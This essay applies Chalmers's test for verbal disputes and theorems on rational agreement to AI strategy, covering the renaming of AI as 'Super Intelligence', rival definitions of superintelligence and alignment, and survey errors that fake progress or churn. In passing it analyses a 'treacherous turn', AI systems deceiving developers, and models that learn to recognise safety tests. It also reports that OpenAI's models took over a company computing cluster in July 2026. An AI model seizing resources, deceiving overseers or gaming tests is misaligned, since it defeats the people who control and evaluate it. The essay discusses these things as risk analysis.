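The test adapts a method from Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) for telling whether people disagree about the world or only about language. Chalmers begins with a story from the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, keeping it between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

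For Chalmers, a dispute is verbal when people disagree about what a term means and the whole dispute arises from that. To find out whether this is so, he suggests the following steps:

1. Ban the disputed term.
2. Look for a sentence without the term that the parties still disagree about, where settling it would help to settle the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, argue about that instead. If there isn't, the dispute was probably only about words.

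When each side has its own definition, Chalmers replaces the word with numbered versions. One philosopher may define freedom as the ability to do what one wants, and another as the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. If they call these freedom₁ and freedom₂, they may find that they agree about both.

The method has limits. The same sentence can cause a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a real one between another, so dismissing a whole debate as verbal is usually too hasty. Some words may also be too basic to replace. People whose language had only one moral term, "good", could not state their moral disagreements without it, but the disagreements would still be real. Jenkins (2013), in *Merely Verbal Disputes*, finds problems with existing accounts of what makes a dispute verbal and proposes another. But Chalmers offers the method only as a rule of thumb, and it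 can be useful without a perfect definition of a verbal dispute.

Agreement can also be merely verbal, as it was over the vague terms of the Cairo population document. This is a particular danger for anyone measuring convergence, because people who think they agree have little reason to check whether they mean the same thing by a word, whereas people who disagree tend to keep talking and may discover that they don't.

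### An order to rename AI

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order changes the government's terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers. SI takes on the existing legal definition of AI, roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that the department is applying the new term to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records.

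If "Agencies should test AI before they buy it" is reworded as "Agencies should test superintelligence (SI) before they buy it", officials will still test the same systems in the same way. The White House argues that the new term better captures what the technology can do, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The most advanced systems have improved enormously, but the definition of SI also covers a simple spam filter, so the label doesn't indicate how capable a system is.

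A change of words can still have practical effects. Chalmers notes that it matters a great deal whether a community counts an act as "torture" or "terrorism", even when nobody disputes what happened. In this case, word choice has become a sign of political loyalty. Giella reports that Trump called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", while Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using the term. A count of who uses which term may reflect party politics more than beliefs about AI. Anyone who measured official interest in superintelligence by counting the word in federal documents would probably find a sharp rise after September 2026, even if officials had given the subject no more thought.

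The substance may change later. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. If Congress amended existing AI laws to use a definition that covered only the most capable systems, those laws would no longer apply to spam filters. Sentences using the old and new terms would call for different actions, so the renaming would fail the translation test.

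### One word for several claims

Also in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban "artificial superintelligence". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines the term as covering systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, systems that developers could easily modify to do so, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The technology executive Guy Zidkia, whom Giella quotes, sets a higher standard, under which superintelligence surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field.

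| Definition | Spam filter | System that matches ordinary people at a broad range of tasks | System that surpasses the best people in every field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zidkia | No | No | Yes |

Someone who wants the government to promote "Super Intelligence" and someone who wants to ban "superintelligence" may therefore disagree less than it seems, because the first may mean medical software, which the second has no wish to ban. They may still disagree about whether to pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running, as the bill would require. That disagreement would remain if both stopped using the word, so it is the part of their dispute worth arguing over.

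The term "AGI" causes similar trouble in forecasts. Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to be able to do 60% of economically valuable tasks by 2028, 95% by 2033 and all of them by 2045. If one uses "AGI" for a system that can do most tasks and the other for a system that can do every task, their AGI dates will be 17 years apart even though they expect the same progress. If the second then adopts the first's definition, their forecasts will appear to converge completely, though neither has learned anything about AI.

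Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, described a future in which AI systems gradually take on more tasks in an interview titled *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). By the time one system can do everything a person can, it may already far outperform people at most things. A definition that requires every human advantage to have disappeared could plausibly give a much later date than one that requires only broad competence.

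The usual risk with the word "alignment" is false agreement. Two researchers may both say that nobody should build superintelligence until someone has solved alignment, but mean different things by "alignment". Call a system aligned₁ if it reliably pursues the aims of whoever controls it, and aligned₂ if it reliably acts in ways that are good for humanity. A system that faithfully served a dictator would be aligned₁ but not aligned₂. The research group AI Impacts lists ten arguments that AI poses an existential risk, one of which is that people who gain much more power through AI may use it to bring about outcomes that most others consider catastrophic. If engineers achieved alignment₁, a researcher who meant alignment₁ might be ready to go ahead, while one who meant alignment₂ might still want safeguards against concentrated power.

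### The same conclusion for different reasons

A field can also keep its vocabulary and its main recommendation while the argument for that recommendation changes. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) found that the argument for giving AI priority had changed in this way.

In Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the argument combines two premises. One is that it will be hard to align advanced AI. The other is that such AI will probably arrive through a sudden jump in the abilities of one system. From these Bostrom concludes that an existential catastrophe is likely. Later arguments often drop the jump, and some do not involve alignment at all. Separating the inferences shows which premise each one needs:

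| Claim | Needs a sudden jump? | Needs an alignment failure? |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else | Yes | No |
| Developers cannot solve alignment by trial and error | Yes | Yes |
| An AI behaves well while it is weak, then turns on people once it can win (a "treacherous turn") | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems throughout the economy gradually push human values aside | No | Yes |
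| People use AI to do deliberate harm | No | No |
| AI makes war between great powers more likely | No | No |
| Competition wears away what people value | No | No |

The jump supports the first three claims in different ways. A system can dominate everyone else only if it is far more powerful than its nearest rivals, which is unlikely if all of them improve gradually. Trial and error works if early mistakes are small enough to survive and similar enough to later ones to learn from. A treacherous turn is harder if weaker systems have already tried clumsily to deceive their developers.

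The researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace made the fourth argument, that human values could fade even if AI advanced gradually. Their argument depends on the gap between AI and people, whereas a decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the best AI and the next best. One reader of Adamczewski's summary argued that developers might not correct the problem early even if progress was gradual, since an early flaw might be obvious but hard to fix, and people might keep using a flawed system because it was useful and "aligned enough". Another reader imagined decades of worsening accidents in which some countries ban the research while others speed it up in the hope that smarter systems will help.

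"AI should be a priority" kept the same wording from 2014 to 2019, but it fails the translation test because the cruxes differ. Strong evidence that progress will be gradual would remove much of the case for someone persuaded by *Superintelligence*, but would make little difference to someone worried about great-power war. More specific advice also differs. A person who expects a sudden jump has reason to fund theoretical alignment work well in advance, since there may be no chance to learn from weaker systems. A person who expects gradual progress can put more money into studying the failures of existing systems, and one who fears war might spend it on diplomacy.

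Some readers doubted that researchers had changed their minds. One suggested that the group's membership had changed instead. Some people in 2010 must already have thought the main danger was bad people using AI, and by 2019 more of them counted as members of the AI safety community. That reader also thought the old and new arguments differed less clearly than they seemed to. Early writers had worried about whether an AI could keep its values while rewriting itself, which is unrelated to sudden growth. Some of the newer worries about arms races depend on people expecting a sudden jump that would reward whoever moves first.

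According to another reader, many people who cite the jump consider it unlikely, perhaps very unlikely, but still likely enough to prepare for. They could become more sceptical of a jump without dropping the argument.

Published arguments cannot show how much of the shift came from new members and how much from existing members changing their minds. That would take a record of what the same people believed at both dates. At least one person, Garfinkel, did change his mind. He told Lempel and colleagues that he had found the classic arguments quite convincing when he first met them, but had since come to doubt several steps, including the assumption of a jump. He also doubted that human preferences are too subtle for a machine to learn, because engineers already train systems to do things that nobody can specify exactly, such as recognising faces. He still thought that work on AI was among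 the best ways to improve the long-run future.

### When new words are progress

New vocabulary is useful when it lets people state a distinction or a test that their old vocabulary obscured. The distinction between sudden and gradual progress in AI is an example. "AI will become far more capable than people" covers both a leap by a single system and a steady advance by many systems, so someone who hears only that sentence can't tell whether to expect warnings before a disaster.

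Gradual and sudden progress lead to different predictions. Garfinkel argued that if progress is gradual and there are serious unsolved safety problems, AI systems should fail in small ways before any can fail in a world-destroying way. If one system improves in a sudden jump, the first serious failure could be the one that destroys the world. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models took over one of the company's computing clusters, which is the kind of limited failure one would expect from Garfinkel's argument.

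The distinction matters because people had often treated the two possibilities as one, and separating them changed which evidence was relevant. Renaming AI "Super Intelligence" did nothing comparable. People could always have expressed the distinction in ordinary English, as they could almost any technical term that has a definition.

The test also has weaknesses. Small failures count against the view that disaster would come without warning, but they do not rule out a later jump. A lack of small failures might mean that alignment is easy or that the jump is still to come. "Gradual" also needs a number. One of Adamczewski's readers was confident that a transition lasting 200 years would be slow enough to be safe, but less and less sure about faster ones. A better question is how long the gap will be between the first AI that tries to deceive its developers and the first that could succeed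 and cause great harm. If one person says three weeks and another says five years, evidence could begin to settle their disagreement.

### Independent support or replacement

When a conclusion survives but the reasons given for it change, several good reasons may have supported it all along or, worryingly, its defenders may have found new reasons because they did not want to give it up.

Dang (2019), in *Do Collaborators in Science Need to Agree?*, argues that scientists who work together do not need to agree broadly on why their shared conclusion is true. Dang holds that a variety of justifications is valuable in its own right, and that a group can be justified in asserting a claim if its disagreement over the reasons is justified. Suppose one researcher believes that AI increases the risk of war because of historical arms races, and another because of formal models of bargaining. Each may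 have good grounds to doubt the other's method. Their joint conclusion can still be well supported, and better protected against a flaw in either method than if both had used the same one. Dang's claim is stronger than the case for incompletely theorized agreements, which may let people act together without giving them more reason to think they are right.

Dang's condition matters, because disagreement over reasons is not always justified. People may hold different reasons simply because they have never compared them. The reasons may also be less separate than they look. AI Impacts warns in a footnote that its ten arguments often do not use independent evidence or describe independent scenarios. If ten arguments described ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% chance, the total risk would be

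1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

If all ten described the same route in different words, it would be 5%. One of the ten is that many experts consider the risk substantial. To the extent that those experts were persuaded by the other nine, treating their opinion as a tenth reason counts the same evidence twice.

One sign of replacement is a conclusion that loses a major reason without losing any strength. Imagine a researcher who in 2014 gives a sudden jump a 50% chance. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if there is a jump and 2% if progress is gradual, for a total of

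0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%.

By 2019 she thinks a jump has only a 10% chance. If nothing else has changed, her estimate should fall to

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%.

If she still says 11%, she must now put the risk under gradual progress at 10%, five times her earlier figure. She may have learned something that justifies the increase, but if she can't say what it was, she has probably adjusted her reasons to keep the same answer. An unchanged recommendation would be less suspicious, since a policy that takes few resources may be worth adopting at either figure.

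The new reason probably has some force of its own if it persuades people who never believed the old one. The suggestion that different people had joined the field is therefore partly reassuring, since someone who had worried about misuse since 2010 did not adopt that worry to rescue an argument about sudden jumps. A new reason that appeals only to people who had already accepted the conclusion deserves closer scrutiny, as suspicious convergence does.

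In 2020 some of the newer arguments still needed that scrutiny. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that many of them consisted of a couple of blog posts from the past year. He would not have felt comfortable advocating millions of dollars of spending or large numbers of career changes if the whole case had depended on those posts. His own advice became weaker. He still wanted the field to grow, partly because so few people worked on it, but he objected to telling people already doing good work elsewhere that AI was much more important.

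## How false reports of progress and of churn arise

Someone can count researchers' views correctly and still be wrong about whether their field is learning. *False progress* means reporting that researchers have converged when they have not, and *false churn* means reporting that they have drifted apart, or keep changing their minds, when they have not. Using a new word for an old idea can cause either mistake, but most causes have nothing to do with vocabulary.

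### Settled questions leave the list

Take ten invented questions in AI strategy, on each of which 60% of researchers favour the leading answer. Over five years, agreement on four of them rises to 95%. People stop debating those four and take up four new ones, on which only 50% agree. Average agreement on the questions now in dispute is

(6 × 60% + 4 × 50%) ÷ 10 = 56%,

while on the original ten it is

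(6 × 60% + 4 × 95%) ÷ 10 = 74%.

A survey of current disputes would show overall agreement falling by four points, even though agreement rose on four questions and fell on none. This false churn arises because the survey leaves out questions that have been settled. For example, AI forecasters no longer debate whether AI can reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so such a survey would omit that question.

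Sometimes many questions leave a field together. Chalmers notes that physics, psychology, linguistics and economics all grew out of philosophy, and that philosophers were left with the questions nobody had found a decisive way to answer. A fixed list of questions keeps the solved ones in the count. David Hilbert posed 23 problems in 1900, and by the time Chalmers wrote, mathematicians had partly solved seven and clearly solved about ten, which a survey of the problems still open would miss.

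Delphi organisers can create the same illusion by dropping items once the experts agree on them. In a study of tic disorders in children, the *Protocol for developing an evidence-based expert consensus on efficacy evaluation* locks such items to save the experts time. Anyone who compared average agreement on the items left in each round might think the experts were agreeing less, because the items they had already agreed on were no longer counted.

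Researchers can also create a false appearance of progress by dropping questions they have given up on. Suppose agreement is 70% on six questions and 50% on four, for an average of 62%. If researchers drop the four, the average rises to 70% even though nobody has learned anything.

Repeating old survey questions guards against false reports of both progress and churn. For its 2020 survey of philosophers, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, planned to repeat the 30 questions from 2009 almost unchanged and add 70 others.

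The form of a question also has to stay the same. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 survey in which machine-learning researchers answered one of two versions of a question about human-level AI. Some gave the probability that it would exist within a certain number of years, and others gave the number of years until that probability reached a certain level. The second version produced timelines 57% shorter. If the first version gave 40 years, the second would give about 17, so an organiser who changed versions from one survey to the next could report a large shift in opinion that never happened.

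Even new answer options can create a false appearance of change. Suppose 50% of philosophers choose view A and 40% choose view B. The next survey makes it easier to choose both, and 5% of respondents move from each view to "both". A falls to 45% and B to 35%, so both seem to be losing support. PhilPapers therefore prefers to measure the *swing*, which is the change in an answer's lead over the average for all answers. A's lead was 5 points before (50 − 45) and is still 5 points (45 − 40), so the swing is zero.

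### The group changes

Suppose 16 of 20 veterans, or 80%, support licensing the largest training runs. Forty newcomers then join the field and split evenly. Support across the whole group is now

(16 + 20) ÷ 60 = 60%,

though nobody has changed their mind. This is the effect that Muehlhauser suspected behind the falling consensus in AI governance. The lower figure is accurate, and a minister who consulted all 60 people would face more disagreement than before. It becomes false churn when someone concludes that the veterans' case for licensing has lost ground among those who had accepted it.

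When dissenters leave, the error is instead a false report of progress. In the Delphi studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, the average panel shrank from about 60 experts in the first round to 47 in the last. If 39 of 60 experts (65%) support a proposal at first and the 13 who leave are all opponents, support rises to 39 of 47 (83%), passing the usual 75% threshold even though no one has changed their mind.

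Real departures are unlikely to be so one-sided, but *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure* warns that people with minority opinions may be more likely to drop out. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?* adds that organisers calculate the final consensus only from those who complete every round, and seldom report openly how the panel has changed. AI strategy has no formal rounds, but people can also leave the field unnoticed. A researcher who decides that the danger is exaggerated has less reason to keep working on it, and will probably be missing from the next survey of the field.

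Organisers can check for this. *Development of a checklist of standard items for processing individual participant data*, another Delphi study, planned to invite people to the second round even if they had missed the first, and to compare the answers of those who withdrew with the answers of those who finished. Surveys that widen their recruitment can make a similar comparison. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed researchers from six publication venues, up from two in earlier editions. It looked separately at people who had published in the original two venues and, where it checked, found opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

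PhilPapers compares its 2009 and 2020 results for departments of similar standing in each year, for the same departments, and for the same people. If the departments' answers change but the same people's answers don't, new staff probably explain the difference.

A steady average can also hide movement. In 2016, machine-learning researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2058. Researchers in a new sample gave 2060 in 2019, which Zhang and colleagues took as a sign of stability. But the forecast from 49 people who answered both times moved from 2062 to 2076, though the shift was not statistically significant in such a small panel. The 2016 survey also asked about a harder milestone, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The new sample was asked about machines that outperform the typical paid worker at over 90% of economically relevant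 tasks. The easier milestone should arrive sooner, so the nearly unchanged date may hide a shift towards later forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel twice forecast AI's effect on society by 2040, nine months apart, on a scale up to 10 where credit cards are at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17. Yet 15% of the participants (roughly 40 people) had raised their forecasts by more than a point, and 11% (roughly 29) had lowered theirs by more than a point. From the two averages alone, it would seem that almost everyone had raised their forecast slightly.

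### The level of detail changes

People often report agreement on a general aim as agreement on a policy. Suppose 19 of 20 researchers want AI companies to report serious accidents. Thirteen of them want a legal duty, and the other six prefer a voluntary scheme. Of the 13, eight would send the reports to a government agency and five to an industry body. Five of the eight would publish the reports. "Researchers agree on accident reporting" is then true of 95% of the group, but only 25% would fully support a bill that required companies to send public reports to a government agency. Citing the 95% as support for the bill would be a false report of progress. Claims of agreement on outside audits of AI companies could mislead in the same way.

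False churn results when a later survey goes into more detail than an earlier one. If the organisers ask about the general aim in 2024 and about the full bill in 2026, support seems to fall from 19 to five. But the researchers may have started arguing about agencies and publication because they had settled the main point.

Agreement on a broad claim can still be knowledge. Chalmers observes that most scientific theories turn out to be false in some respect, but scientists may still have converged on the right broad class of theories. Nineteen people who agree that companies should report accidents have ruled out letting companies conceal them. A surveyor can find out how far the agreement extends by asking the same people both the general and the detailed question, in the same words at both dates.

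### One kind of convergence stands in for another

Mistaking a shared recommendation for a shared forecast produces a false report of progress. In the joint essay in Asterisk, all six authors want governments to watch for a secret "intelligence explosion", a burst of rapid progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. A reader who saw only that recommendation might conclude that all six expect one. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen do, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that obstacles such as a lack of real-world data could hold progress back. They can all support the same precaution because secrecy would make oversight harder whichever forecast is right.

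Forecasts can also converge while agreement on policy breaks down. Suppose 20 researchers each support a policy only if they put the risk of catastrophe above 5%. Ten put it at 10% and ten at 40%, so all 20 support the policy. New evidence then lowers the first group's estimate to 4% and the second group's to 6%. The gap between the forecasts has shrunk from 30 percentage points to two, but the vote on the policy has gone from 20–0 to 10–10. An observer would report convergence or a split depending on whether they tracked only the forecasts or only the votes.

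False reports of churn are likely when people infer advice from forecasts. Since April 2025, forecast dates for powerful AI have moved back and forth, while the transparency measures shared by the two camps have hardly changed. An observer who looked only at the dates might assume that the forecasters' policy advice was equally unsettled. A useful record would list each person's forecasts, recommendations and reasons separately, with dates.

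### New arguments are easier to publish than old ones

Editors have little reason to publish an article arguing that a familiar recommendation is still correct, but an argument that overturns it is news. Suppose 80 of 100 researchers support a policy and 20 oppose it. In one year, 5% of the supporters and 40% of the opponents write about it, producing four articles in favour and eight against. Two-thirds of the articles then criticise a policy that 80% of the researchers support.

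We can only guess how large this effect is in AI strategy. Chalmers raises the hypothesis that philosophers gain more from disagreeing than scientists do, but he doubts that such social differences alone could explain why philosophers converge less. Some work in AI strategy also never becomes public, as Muehlhauser said of research on intermediate goals, so the published articles may be unrepresentative in other ways.

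Publication can also create false progress. If one enthusiastic supporter writes 30 essays and the critics stay silent, a divided field looks united. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) describes a survey of researchers who work on language technology. It focused on controversies where social media or a few dominant voices might lead researchers to misjudge their colleagues' views, and it asked respondents to predict the field's opinions as well as give their own. The survey was modeled on the 2009 PhilPapers project, where 727 people predicted the results of the main survey, according to PhilPapers. If strategists predicted that a third of their colleagues supported a policy and the true share was four-fifths, the literature would probably have misled even the people who write it. The method works less well a second time, and PhilPapers planned to omit the predictions in 2020 because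 philosophers already knew the earlier results.

Journalists also have reason to prefer stories about change. Around the start of 2026, several newspapers reported that the forecasters behind *AI 2027* had delayed their predictions. The forecasters had moved their dates later, but AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says the articles compared an old most likely year with a new median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%. These can be far apart. If someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years, the most likely year is 2027 and the median falls in 2030. A reporter who compared the two would report a three-year delay in a forecast that had not changed. Some articles also presented results based on Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's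 view.

A dated record of each person's median shows which changes were real. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a delay of two to three years, though he has since moved his dates earlier again. The same record, which the AI Futures Project extends back to 2018, also shows a convergence that the headlines missed. In 2021 Kokotajlo's median was 2029 and Lifland's was 2060, and by January 2026 the gap had narrowed from 31 years to about four. This is hardly churn, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be, because the two now work together and share a forecasting model.

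### Errors and checks

| Error | False progress | False churn | Record that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out questions that people have settled | No | Yes | The original questions, asked again beside new ones |
| Leaving out questions that people have given up on | Yes | No | The original questions, asked again beside new ones |
| Changing the form of a question or its answer options | Yes | Yes | The exact wording of both surveys |
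| Mistaking newcomers' views for changes of mind | Yes | Yes | A fixed panel, with newcomers reported separately |
| Ignoring dissenters who have left | Yes | No | The last answers of those who left, compared with the answers of those who stayed |
| Comparing a general aim with a detailed policy | Yes | Yes | Both questions, put to the same people at both dates |
| Inferring forecasts from recommendations, or the reverse | Yes | Yes | Separate dated lists of each person's forecasts, recommendations and reasons |
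| Judging opinion by what people publish | Yes | Yes | A survey of members' views and of what they think their colleagues believe; dated recommendations that include the unchanged ones |
| Comparing a most-likely year with a median, or one person's forecast with another's | Yes | Yes | Dated forecasts that name the person and the statistic |

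## Which kinds of convergence strategic questions allow

Whether lasting disagreement counts against AI strategists depends on how much agreement their questions allow. Economists and statisticians have proved several results about when rational people who disagree will come to agree. These results rest on assumptions, most of which don't hold in AI strategy.

### When rational people must agree

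Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people must assign the same probability to an event if they have the same *priors* and their current probabilities for the event are *common knowledge*. Priors are the probabilities they would assign before seeing any evidence. Common knowledge means that both people know the current probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two people have seen quite different evidence.

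Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people consider every bias equally likely, and each makes one private toss. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Agreement takes longer if neither knows how much evidence the other has. Suppose each makes four tosses, and one gets three heads while the other gets one. With these priors, the chance of another head is (heads + 1) ÷ (tosses + 2), so their estimates are again 4/6 and 2/6. But neither can tell whether the other's number comes from one toss or several, so each may give more weight to their own tosses. They have to keep exchanging revised estimates, and Aumann's result implies they will stop revising only when their estimates are equal. AI strategists who state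 their probabilities once in a survey have completed only the first round of this process.

Aumann acknowledged that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree about probabilities, and gave as one reason that they may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) lists four further assumptions that the proof leaves unstated, including that it is common knowledge that both people revise their beliefs by the standard rule of probability. Aumann also observed that methods such as Delphi make sense if people are indirectly exchanging information, but not if their priors differ.

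In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins dealt with different priors. They proved that if two people see the same endless stream of evidence, their predictions about the rest of it will eventually merge, provided that neither rules out anything the other considers possible. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* illustrates merging with a sceptic who puts the chance of heads at 1/9 and an optimist who puts it at 8/9. In this example, the gap between their predictions after n tosses is

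7 ÷ (n + 9).

In QuantEcon's coin-toss simulation, the gap between the sceptic's and the optimist's probability of heads on the next toss starts at 78 percentage points, falls to 10 after 61 tosses and is about one after 600. (For a coin with a fixed bias, a different theorem guarantees that their forecasts merge.) They can still disagree about the distant future. After 600 tosses, 64% of which were heads, they were still 23 points apart on the probability that the share of heads would stay above roughly 64% in the long run.

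If someone gives an event a probability of exactly zero, no evidence will change their mind. Very small probabilities have a similar effect when evidence is scarce. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration put the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a billion. Someone who starts at 20% would reach 50% after two independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The sceptic would need about 30 such pieces, because 2³⁰ is about a billion.

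### Different readings of the same evidence

The merging theorem is about predictions of future evidence. People usually care more about what the evidence means, and they may disagree about that forever. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that a tiny doubt about how to interpret evidence can be enough to cause such lasting disagreement.

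Here is the paper's main example, with invented numbers and an AI setting. Ana and Ben want to know whether today's alignment methods will work on superhuman systems. At first Ana thinks the chance that they will is 1/3, and Ben thinks it is 2/3. Both then watch the same endless series of safety tests.

Ana expects AI systems to pass 70% of the tests if the methods will work and 30% if they won't, give or take one percentage point. Ben expects 75% and 25%, with the same margin. Each also allows a 1% chance that the tests are uninformative, in which case any pass rate is equally likely whether or not the methods will work.

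Suppose that systems pass 70% of the tests. If the methods will work, the probability density that Ana gives to this result (roughly, how strongly she expected it) is

0.01 + 0.99 ÷ 0.02 = 49.51.

For her, a 70% pass rate has a density of 49.51 if they will work and only 0.01 if they won't. Her odds that they will work were 1 to 2 and are now 49.51 to 0.02, or about 2,475 to 1, so she is 99.96% sure. Ben expected a pass rate of 75% or 25%. For him, a 70% pass rate has a density of 0.01 either way, so he concludes that the tests are uninformative and stays at 2/3.

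| Long-run pass rate | Ana's probability that the methods will work | Ben's | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 33% | 99.99% | 67 |
| 70% | 99.96% | 67% | 33 |
| 50% | 33% | 67% | 33 |
| 30% | 0.01% | 67% | 67 |
| 25% | 33% | 0.04% | 33 |

The gap starts at 33 points and never falls below that, whatever the pass rate. Before the tests, Ana and Ben are each about 99% sure that they will learn the truth and that the other won't. Afterwards they make the same predictions about future tests, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem requires, but still disagree about alignment.

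Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for any model in which people would otherwise agree, some arbitrarily small uncertainty prevents agreement. Not every small uncertainty does, and the outcome depends on how people treat surprising results. In one standard version of the problem, agreement survives if the probability of large surprises falls off very quickly, as it does in a normal distribution, but not if it falls off slowly. Even when people end up disagreeing, their views may stay close for a long time first.

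People often have good reason to doubt what evidence means. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence of one, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest that something is wrong with the measurements. Likewise, an AI model that passes every safety test may be safe, or may have learned to recognise tests.

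AI strategists are far from meeting the conditions of these theorems. They start from different views of how the world usually changes. Much of their evidence is unpublished or confidential to AI companies, so their reasons are not common knowledge. They get no repeated evidence about catastrophes. In the adversarial collaboration, even people on the same side drew opposite conclusions from the same hypothetical test result. Lasting disagreement about the long run therefore does not prove that anyone is irrational. The conditions come closest to holding for near-term forecasts, where everyone sees the same results and often agrees on what they mean.

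### Premises that people can deny cheaply

Chalmers attributes the lack of convergence in philosophy to the weakness of its main method, argument. Mathematicians start from axioms and scientists from observations, and both can reach surprising conclusions from premises that nearly everyone accepts. When philosophers argue for a strong conclusion, their opponents can almost always deny a premise without giving up much.

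The result is what Chalmers calls "sophisticated disagreement". People learn what else they must believe to keep their position, and they replace crude versions of it with better ones. A dispute about whether a single AI project would be safer than several rivals might go like this:

- A supporter argues that close rivals cut corners on safety and that a single project would have no rivals.
- A critic replies that a national project would still have rivals abroad.
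- The supporter proposes an international project instead.
- The critic accepts that this would end the race, but fears that whoever ran the project would have too much power.
- The supporter adds a rule that several governments must approve each major decision.

Nobody now defends the original proposal, and the critic has dropped the objection about foreign rivals. The two sides still disagree about whether to have a single project.

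Arguments have more effect on people who haven't yet taken a side. Chalmers felt he had persuaded more people that the mind can extend into tools such as notebooks than that the mind is not wholly physical. Few people had firm views on the first question, while many did on the second. AI strategists may therefore find it easier to agree on a new question if they discuss it before anyone has built a career on an answer.

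Chalmers considers seven deeper explanations for why philosophers converge less, including distance from data, flaws in human reasoning and the possibility that some questions have no objective answer. He thinks all seven may be partly right but that together they still don't explain what makes philosophical questions special. In a footnote, he adds that social scientists also converge less than physicists or chemists, although they are closer to data than philosophers. He suspects that the complexity and messiness of social systems is especially relevant in their case. The outcomes that AI strategy deals with are far from any data and also depend on complex social systems, such as governments and companies.

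Chalmers still thinks philosophers have made more modest kinds of progress. They have agreed on many *negative theses*, which rule something out. For example, most accept that knowledge is not simply justified true belief. Someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a justified true belief about the time, but doesn't know the time. Chalmers asked philosophers online for arguments that nearly all their colleagues consider successful, and the great majority of the suggestions were arguments *against* fairly specific views.

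Philosophers also agree on *conditional theses*, which state what follows if something else is true. They have found new positions and better arguments, and they better understand how the arguments bear on the big questions. They may even have converged somewhat on the answers. Chalmers suggests that if the popular answers are right, perhaps 10–20% more philosophers in 2009 than in 1809 held true beliefs about the big questions of 1809.

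AI strategists can make progress in the same ways. People can accept the negative thesis that a sudden jump in AI's abilities is not the only route to catastrophe, whatever they think of the overall danger. They can also accept the conditional thesis that if a small laboratory could build superintelligence, controls on large computing clusters will not be enough, even if they disagree about whether a small laboratory could. The conditional identifies what a minister needs to find out, though not what the minister should do. If evidence about small laboratories arrives, both sides will already know what follows from it.

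### Progress without agreement

Some philosophers deny that progress requires convergence. Smith (2024) argues in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress* that for many philosophical questions, agreement gives no reason to think the shared answer is true.

Smith starts from the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If people judge independently and each has a better than even chance of being right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. With 101 people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, so agreement on an answer is evidence against it.

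Philosophers read and influence one another, but Smith thinks they may still be independent enough, because they seldom adopt a view merely because a colleague holds it. The competence condition is less likely to hold, because people tend to interpret evidence as supporting what they already believe. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies about whether it deters murder, and each group found the study that supported its own view more convincing. Intelligence does not protect people from this bias. Smith concludes that we have no good reason to believe philosophers do better than chance on many of their questions.

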